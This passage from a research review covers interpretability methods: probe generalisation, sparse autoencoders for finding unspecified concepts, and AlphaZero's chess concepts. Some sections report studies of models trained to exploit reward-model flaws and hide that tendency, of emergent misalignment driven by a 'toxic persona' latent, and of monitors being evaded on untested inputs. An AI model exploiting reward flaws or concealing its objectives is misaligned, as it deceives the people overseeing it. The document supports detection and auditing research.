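Using more datasets does not solve the problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets, and the best probe design averaged 0.918 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.998 with random splits. Scores depended much more on which dataset was held out than on which probe design was used.

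Holding out one dataset may still be too lenient a test if a similar one remains in the training data. Fomin's benchmark has two collections of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe recognised 71 per cent of these requests when one collection was held out at a time, but only 45 per cent when both were. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a steeper drop with a direction meant to detect rule violations and unsafe text. Its average AUROC was 0.849 when it was fitted and tested on the same dataset, 0.728 when the test dataset was held out, and close to 0.5 when that dataset's whole family, regulatory or safety, was held out. A classifier that used only word frequencies also scored 0.728 on held-out datasets, so the activations gave no advantage on average.

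A stricter test would sort the data into kinds of input, such as direct requests, role-play and instructions hidden in documents, and put all similar datasets into the same kind. Each kind should contain examples with and without the concept, so that the detector cannot score well just by recognising the kind. The researchers then withhold one kind and fit the detector to the others. They must also choose the layer, design and alarm threshold without using the withheld kind, which they can do by holding out each of the remaining kinds in turn. They repeat this for every kind and report each result separately, because an average could hide a kind on which the detector fails completely. Alongside each result, they report that of a classifier that uses only the words.

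Kramár and colleagues followed part of this procedure by keeping long inputs out of both training and validation. But they had developed the new designs to cope with long inputs, and they used test results when selecting one. That design's 3 per cent miss rate is good evidence of how it handles long inputs, but weaker evidence of how it would handle another, unexpected change.

The number of kinds of input also limits what such a test can establish, however many examples of each kind it includes. If a detector worked on ten kinds drawn at random from all those it might be used on, it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. In practice, researchers test the kinds they have collected rather than a random sample, and someone trying to evade a monitor will look for a kind that wasn't tested.

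## Finding concepts that nobody specified in advance

The probes in the last few sections all detected concepts that a researcher had chosen, such as lies or malicious prompts. Researchers also hope to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A concept can be unknown in three senses:

- People know the concept but do not suspect that it matters. Every editor knows what surprise is, but may not know that headlines about surprised people get more clicks.
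- People know the concept but do not expect to find it inside a particular network. The developers of a chat model might not expect it to represent flaws in the system that scored its answers during training.
- People have no word for the concept. Hewitt and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, argue that machines have concepts that human vocabulary cannot name.

### Why probes and lists miss them

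As Sharkey and colleagues objected, researchers can only use a probe to confirm what someone already suspected. They label headlines for surprise only if they have a reason to think surprise matters, and annotators cannot mark examples of a concept they have no word for. A researcher could fit a probe to clicks instead, but its direction would combine everything that predicts clicks without identifying the separate factors.

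When a unit is named by searching a list of candidate concepts, some candidate always scores highest, even if none describes the unit well. Zhang and colleagues looked at 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and, for each letter of the alphabet, took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect something like "b near the start". A search through the 26 letters would still label it "starts with b". A minimum score, such as the IoU of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required, can leave a badly matched unit unnamed, but it does not show what the unit detects.

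Open-ended descriptions do not depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance. A language model that reads the excerpts on which a latent is active can describe a familiar concept that no researcher had thought to propose. This is less useful when the concept has no ready word, because the language model tends to offer the nearest familiar idea. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 examples of tokens that did and did not activate a latent, and asked it for a rule of at most 20 words. One rule for "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample did not contain activating and non-activating tokens in their true proportions, which favoured rules that were too broad.

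### When the concept is the answer

SAEs did poorly in most of the earlier comparisons with probes. Peng and colleagues argue that this is because those tasks started from a known concept. They say SAEs do badly when the concept is an input to the task ("does this text mention dogs?") and well when it is the output ("what predicts clicks on a headline?"). They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer, even if it is familiar once revealed. Their argument therefore applies much more to the first two senses above than to concepts without a name.

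They give two reasons for the difference. One is that there are many good alternatives to an SAE when the concept is already known, including probes on the raw activations, which have access to information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. But an SAE, unlike a probe, produces thousands of fairly specific candidate concepts, and a researcher can pick the ones that predict an outcome.

The other reason is that mistakes are easier to correct. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only half of the headlines that mention surprise. A detector built on the latent will miss the other half. But a researcher looking for hypotheses can read the latent's label, have people or a language model mark which headlines mention surprise, and test the idea without using the latent again.

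This second argument holds for false leads but not for missed concepts. If the SAE has no latent for surprise, or one too unreliable to predict clicks, no later check will reveal the omission. The gaps in training text and the absorption described earlier can therefore still prevent discoveries. Peng and colleagues also accept that their distinction isn't absolute, since some recent methods using SAEs have done well on known concepts.

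### From headlines to hypotheses

The clearest example of this approach is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025). One of their datasets came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown each visitor one of two headlines for the same article. They wanted to find what distinguishes the headline with the higher click rate. They used 8,800 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for testing.

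1. An embedding model turned each headline into 1,536 numbers, and an SAE learned on the order of a thousand latents from them. This step did not use the clicks.
2. A regression predicted the clicks from the latents, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjusted the penalty until 20 latents remained.
3. GPT-4o read ten headlines that activated a latent strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and described the difference. For each latent it wrote three descriptions, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted which of 200 sampled headlines activated the latent strongly.

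The 20 descriptions are hypotheses about what predicts clicks. To test them, GPT-4o-mini marked which concepts appeared in each held-out headline, and a new regression predicted clicks from those marks alone. A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 hypotheses.

A theorem in the paper says how much predictive power a label can lose. Let S be the separation, the difference between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

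S(label) ≥ S(latent) − ε

where ε is 1 minus the lower of the label's precision and recall, divided by the share of texts that lack the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is smaller. Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20 and is inactive on 95 per cent of texts, and its label is equally rare. If precision and recall are both 0.9, ε is about 0.105, so the label's separation is at least 0.095. If they are 0.7, ε is about 0.32 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The held-out test is therefore essential for any label that is only roughly right.

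Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's units. HypoGenic gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. BERTopic groups texts into topics. The other two datasets were restaurant reviews, where the outcome was the star rating, and speeches in the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party.

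| Method | Significant headline hypotheses, out of 20 | AUROC of all 20 on headlines | Significant on all three datasets, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE method | 15 | 0.69 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 24 |
| HypoGenic | 3 | 0.65 | 20 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 23 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock had the higher click rate 16 percentage points more often than other headlines. Headlines that asked the reader a question had the higher rate 12 points less often, and those that described something that helped a community had it 16 points less often. The largest difference, 26 points, was for headlines that mentioned photographs or images, but this concept alone had an AUROC of only 0.51 because few headlines mention them.

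An earlier study had used a language model to find five hypotheses about the same headlines, and these predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new hypotheses raised the AUROC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant, so they captured information that the earlier five did not.

Randomly assigning visitors shows that the choice of headline caused the difference in clicks, but not which property of the headline was responsible, since two headlines usually differ in several ways. The held-out headlines came from the same website, so the results may not apply elsewhere. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example of a misleading discovery from political speech. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, although parks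 are not a particularly partisan subject.

### What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers have also looked for unexpected concepts in how a language model produces its answers, rather than in texts such as headlines. Peng and colleagues describe an example by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced a model's computation with a close relative of the SAE. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". As soon as it finished that line, features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had chosen a rhyme before writing the second line, and intervention experiments supported that interpretation. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented the sum of a number near 40 and a number near 50. Few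 people would have thought to fit probes for these concepts at those points, although the concepts themselves are familiar.

In a more demanding test, investigators try to find something that another group has hidden. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of those flaws. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. They then trained it to conceal this tendency.

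Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the flaws. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | A latent related to the flaws | 1.5 | 1.5 |
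| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | Odd behaviour, prefilled replies, then such a latent | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | The model's replies only | Not discovered | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 3 used prefilled replies, which the investigator begins and the model completes. The team began them with a supposed hidden note about what not to mention, and some completions referred to reward models. Team 1's only active member instead gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents that became active. After inspecting almost 200 latents, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the invented documents.

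The 90-minute time probably overstates how fast SAEs are. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs and split it only after one member had solved the problem before most of the others were awake, so Team 1's time is the time of the fastest person in a larger group.

Marks and colleagues later found that a simple text search could have replaced the SAE. They ranked the training documents by similarity to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so the latent may have responded to text about AI behaviour without revealing anything hidden in the model.

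SAEs did better when the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model adds chocolate to a recipe. Searching for similar text usually failed here because a recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models, but latents related to the flaws were active. In over 90 per cent of ordinary conversations, two of these latents were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Only 83 of a million latents were active there that often, few enough for an auditor to read them all. But Marks and colleagues thought of this check only after noticing one of the two latents, and nobody has shown that an uninformed auditor would try it.

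All three successful teams found documents that stated the flaws, but a real unwanted objective might arise without such documents. Two later results suggest that auditors may not always need them. Anthropic repeated the exercise's training on Llama 3.3 70B and found that a latent related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the flaws. Simple methods that used only the model's replies failed. The latent came from the original Llama model, so it presumably did not depend on the invented documents. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes natural language autoencoders, which produce written descriptions of activations. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, automated auditors using these autoencoders did better than other methods and could succeed without the training data.

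### Comparing a model before and after training

A researcher who has two versions of a model can look for the concepts that changed between them. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes two steps. Researchers first select the latents whose activations differ most between the two versions, then test whether those latents affect the model's answers.

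*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that several of the selected latents represented kinds of character, and that one for a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Increasing its activation made the model more misaligned, and decreasing it reduced the misalignment. The latent also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before misalignment appeared in their sampled answers. Although a toxic character is a familiar idea, it was not an obvious explanation for the effects of insecure code.

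The finding extends beyond one company's model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after similar training. Latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and to being an assistant became less active. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

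These interventions are stronger evidence than a latent's label alone, because they show that the latent affects behaviour. But the researchers already knew that the model was misaligned and had the earlier version for comparison. The method identifies what changed between the two versions, so it cannot reveal a problem equally present in both.

### An image class that the SAE never saw

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing from an SAE's training data. They removed tench, a freshwater fish, from the ten classes in Imagenette, a small image collection, and trained SAEs on the other nine. They then used labelled pictures of tench to look for a combination of latents that were all active on tench but not on other images.

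| SAE design | Best F1 for tench, class included in training | Best F1, class left out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the K largest latents | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single latent reached 0.98. Without it, a combination of latents learned from other classes could still identify most pictures of tench. For the ReLU design, 94 per cent of the images that the combination selected were tench, but it found only 61 per cent of the tench pictures.

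Tench was an easy case because it was the class that a linear classifier could most easily separate from the rest. The researchers withheld tench images only from the SAE. The activations came from DINOv3, a separate image network that might already have represented the fish well. The experiment also tested detection more than discovery, because the researchers needed labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination of latents. Someone who had never heard of a tench would find no latent for it and would have no reason to combine those particular ones.

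Researchers can search through combinations of latents without labels, but even an SAE with only 4,000 latents has about 8 million pairs. In the Gemma experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe the tokens on which two latents were both active, and a short rule fitted 31 per cent of these overlaps well. One latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting overlapped on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete", a recognisable group of editing commands. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning.

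### Could a language model simply read the data?

Having a language model read the texts and propose concepts directly might be simpler, since it has to describe the latents anyway, but this used to cost more than using an SAE. For the congressional speeches, the SAE method of Movva and colleagues took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. HypoGenic took nearly 10 hours and cost $11, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70, although both used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. The SAE can process every speech cheaply, and the language model then describes only the 20 selected latents, whereas the other methods use a language model to check hypotheses against each text.

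Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found an advantage for SAEs. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents in the model's SAE became active, then compared how often each latent was active in different sets of texts. In one comparison, they found that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. This method found larger differences, on average, than a language model did by reading the texts, and methods based only on language models cost two to eight times as much.

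The SAE's advantage was clearest for rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found or missed them depending on the order of the texts. But an SAE's list of concepts can also have gaps. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents had published descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, which released the SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content. Safety researchers might particularly want to find such features.

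Xu and colleagues' results for SAEs are mixed. They planted six known differences between two sets of summaries of congressional bills, three on government and the economy and three on social policy, and checked whether each method recovered the three on social policy. When both kinds of topic were equally common, the standard SAE method's hypotheses were closer in meaning to the true differences (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.33 for a language model), but they were no better at identifying the right texts (an F1 of 0.39, against 0.33 to 0.41). When the social-policy topics were much rarer in one of the two sets, the language model's F1 fell below 0.1 and the SAE method's fell to 0.23, the same as a random baseline. The SAE method reached 0.53 only after the researchers specified which topics to compare within and gave rare topics more weight. Some prior knowledge of where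 to look therefore made more difference than the choice between the two standard methods.

Better use of language models has since removed much of the SAE's advantage. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models from their replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. The second was an improved version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the different results are not simply a disagreement between rival research groups.

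The language model's hypotheses differed from the SAE method's more in kind than in quality. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, which make up a table. Only the language model detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Length is a property of the whole reply, and a latent that responds to particular tokens may not represent it.

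*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a language-model agent that proposes hypotheses and also writes code to test them against the data. It was the most accurate method in nine of ten benchmark settings, which included data from other periods and sources, and it beat both HypoGenic and the method of Movva and colleagues. One of its hypotheses depended on how a comment ranked within its discussion thread, and an SAE that encodes each comment separately has no latent for that rank.

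The claim that a language model can do an SAE's job of finding patterns in text is now largely right, though SAEs may still be cheaper for very large collections and better at noticing rare combinations. It doesn't follow that reading text can replace looking inside a network. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither method discovered this, because the assumption hardly ever affected the model's replies to the test prompts, and the SAE was applied to those replies, not to the activations of the model that wrote them. Kempf and colleagues think access to that model's activations might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

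## Telling a new concept from an artefact, and naming it

Researchers can test a lie detector on labelled lies, but they have no labelled examples of a concept that nobody specified. A latent that seems to represent a new concept may be an accident of one training run, or a combination of several familiar concepts. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and the simplest way to get some is to retrain the SAE.

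### Training the autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

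In the small language model Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of about 32,000 latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had convincing labels. One label, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear in another SAE, and any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

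Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to see which latents reappear. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few were close to that average, since many recurred almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The higher overall figure is probably due in part to a smaller dictionary and a looser test, which compared only decoder directions.

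The unstable latents had less effect on the model's predictions. Switching them off did little harm, even when the researchers switched off four for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Their labels also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

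But an unstable latent can still reflect something real in the network. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the best match for any direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents in each run together spanned much the same part of the activation space, though individual latents did not recur. In such cases the region is a real feature of the network, but the way one SAE divides it is partly arbitrary.

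Sparse coding, which doesn't use an SAE's encoder, gives more consistent results than SAEs across training runs. When Choi and colleagues tested both on four small vision and language models, the strengths sparse coding assigned to the same inputs had an average correlation of 0.78 between runs, compared with about 0.57 for six SAE designs. Its matched directions were also more similar, though the best SAE design was only 2 per cent behind.

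Choi and colleagues also found that, on artificial data with known concepts, methods that agreed more closely across seeds recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). This supports using consistency as evidence of correctness, but they point out that consistency doesn't prove recovery. For example, a variant of their method without a penalty on near-duplicate directions scored higher for consistency on the image model CLIP than the full version did (0.85 compared with 0.78), although 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates. Errors that the training objective favours, such as absorption, should also recur whatever the seed.

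### Comparing with random dictionaries

A latent can also look meaningful by luck, because some directions in a very large dictionary will match something by chance. The earlier probing comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values. The paper also compared labels and edits, using SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B. It added a "soft-frozen" kind, in which each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

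The labels for a fully trained SAE's latents predicted their activity with an average accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for a soft-frozen SAE. Some latents in the soft-frozen SAEs had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The researchers also tried to edit single facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there. On this task, the fully trained SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most settings, and the soft-frozen one scored up to 0.78.

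The soft-frozen SAE is only a partly random baseline, because it still has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. The gaps were wider when parts were completely frozen. A frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, and only about 30 per cent of the latents with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7. Training does improve a dictionary, but a high label score for a single latent doesn't show that training produced it.

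A test on artificial activations with 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others, gave a more worrying result. All four SAE designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. Concepts that people have overlooked may well be rare, so an SAE that reconstructs activations well may still have missed them.

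The control is more useful when trained and untrained dictionaries give very different results. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how proteins fold. In its SAE, 13.7 per cent of latents matched an entry in Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Luck would therefore explain only about a twelfth of the matches. But the comparison can't show whether the other 86 per cent of latents represent real concepts, and any new concept would be among those.

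### One concept or several

A latent that recurs and beats a random baseline might still be a bundle. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues propose that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C·T(m)

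where C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two are compatible, since common features can persist while many rare ones change from run to run.

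The remaining directions in a small SAE may be what Peng and colleagues call molecules, which are mixtures of atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A researcher with only that SAE might have looked for a subtle idea behind all three. In the largest SAE, separate latents responded to each, so the smaller SAE's latent probably grouped them only because they share a word.

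A concept that seems to split in one SAE can also reappear as a single latent in a larger one. In an SAE with 512 latents, one was active on at least 88 per cent of the examples starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent was active on every "ah" example but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the others. With 131,072, a single latent again covered at least 93 per cent of each group. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many latents active per input as the largest, so it was partly due to an overly strict sparsity setting.

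Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but nothing shows that an even larger one wouldn't split them. Whether something counts as one concept can also depend on the method. When Choi and colleagues enlarged their dictionary fourfold, six directions for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes replaced a single direction for golden retrievers, but ordinary SAEs of the same two sizes kept an almost identical retriever latent.

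Perhaps a dictionary should contain both the broad concept and its parts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) say that a child concept, such as "tennis racket", should be more specific than its parent, "tennis". The parent should be active whenever the child is, and usually at least as strongly. They tested six SAE designs on image models, and in most cases looked for parents and children by checking which latents tended to be active together.

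Most designs produced hierarchies with only two levels. The exception was an SAE trained to work at several levels of sparsity, and about a third of the latents in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. Even when parent and child were both active, the parent's activation was often weaker when the child's was stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Building a hierarchy into the SAE's design helped little, because the supposed children were hardly ever more specific than their parents.

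One of the hierarchies grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool". CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and English uses the same word for all three, though nothing in the pictures unites them. One could reasonably call this group both an accident of language and a concept the network really has. Another hierarchy placed angels among the birds, presumably because of their wings.

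### Names for concepts without a word

Automatic labels tend to fall back on familiar ideas, and this is hard to spot from the labels alone. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote a description for each of the 16,384 latents in a protein model's dictionary, under 14 headings such as binding sites and structural motifs. If some of those latents represent something biologists have no term for, the descriptions are unlikely to reveal it.

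A low label score can indicate a new concept, because a familiar name forced onto an unfamiliar concept will predict the latent's activity badly. But a low score can also come from a bundled latent, a noisy one or a careless labeller, and low scores are too common to identify new concepts on their own. In the original study of GPT-2 XL, as Feldhus and Kopf recount, only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8.

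A wrong name can also get a high score, because the usual tests contain as many active excerpts as inactive ones. Suppose a latent is active on one excerpt in 1,000, and its name fits 80 per cent of those excerpts and 2 per cent of the rest. On a balanced test, predicting the latent's activity from the name would be right 89 per cent of the time. In the whole corpus, however, the latent is active on only about 4 per cent of the excerpts that fit the name. The name describes something much broader than what the latent detects, and it leaves out whatever distinguishes the latent's excerpts, which may be the new concept.

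Testing the name on excerpts that fit it but do not activate the latent would expose the mistake, but would not supply a better name. To find one, somebody has to study the examples and work out what they have in common. One group of researchers asked some of the world's best chess players to try this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because programs play it better than people do. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may encode the familiar ones in a less readable form.

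Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind the choice would be more present along the preferred line, so they looked for a sparse direction v by solving

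minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the preferred and inferior lines. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a plan avoids. (A vector of zeros satisfies every constraint, so a working version also needs some margin.) They took the positions from AlphaZero's own games, choosing ones where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

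This gave them many candidates, including some that described only a single position. They used two filters to select the useful and unfamiliar ones.

1. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected other positions that satisfied its constraints. They chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage, including the requirement for a suitable student, removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
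2. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild v from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in games between human grandmasters. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters. The second filter probably favours novelty slightly, because the vectors were fitted to AlphaZero's games. It also compares the concepts with what grandmasters have played, which may not include everything grandmasters know.

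Schut and colleagues used puzzles rather than names to try to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They argue that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and that a really new concept may need a new word. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

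| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes that add up to 11 over 13 concepts, with two falls and three ties, can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error suggests.

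The study also had no control group of grandmasters. It did have one for the AI students, and those trained on the concept positions did better than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without a similar comparison for the grandmasters, the study can't rule out that they simply learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

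One concept shows how hard naming can be. In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, and only then retreats to that square. The weakness later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals, which would fit many chess games. They admit that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. Nevertheless, the score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

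### Missing annotations in biology

Biologists can check some discoveries against evidence that neither the network nor the SAE produced. *InterPLM* (2024) reports latents in the protein model ESM-2 that were active where Swiss-Prot had no matching label. One latent was usually active at a single position in a pattern called the Nudix motif. It was also strongly active on a protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot but whose entry in another database, InterPro, referred to a Nudix motif. Other databases confirmed some missing labels for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. A third latent suggested where certain proteins bind magnesium and a sugar carrier called UDP, but those sites still need testing.

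The confirmed cases were new examples of known concepts, so they show that a detector can find examples missing from the labels, but not that it has found a concept unknown to biologists. Labels often have gaps, though. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short protein motifs in organisms such as animals and plants had only about 350 entries in 2025. A latent without a match may therefore represent a real motif that nobody has catalogued.

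Tests by other researchers can make a discovery look less general. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, with latents that correspond to many known biological concepts. One latent appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested this latent and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After some processing, its average correlation with the correct answers was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. That is a good result for a latent learned without labels, but testing it only on the cleanest genomes would not have shown how it behaved in the rest.

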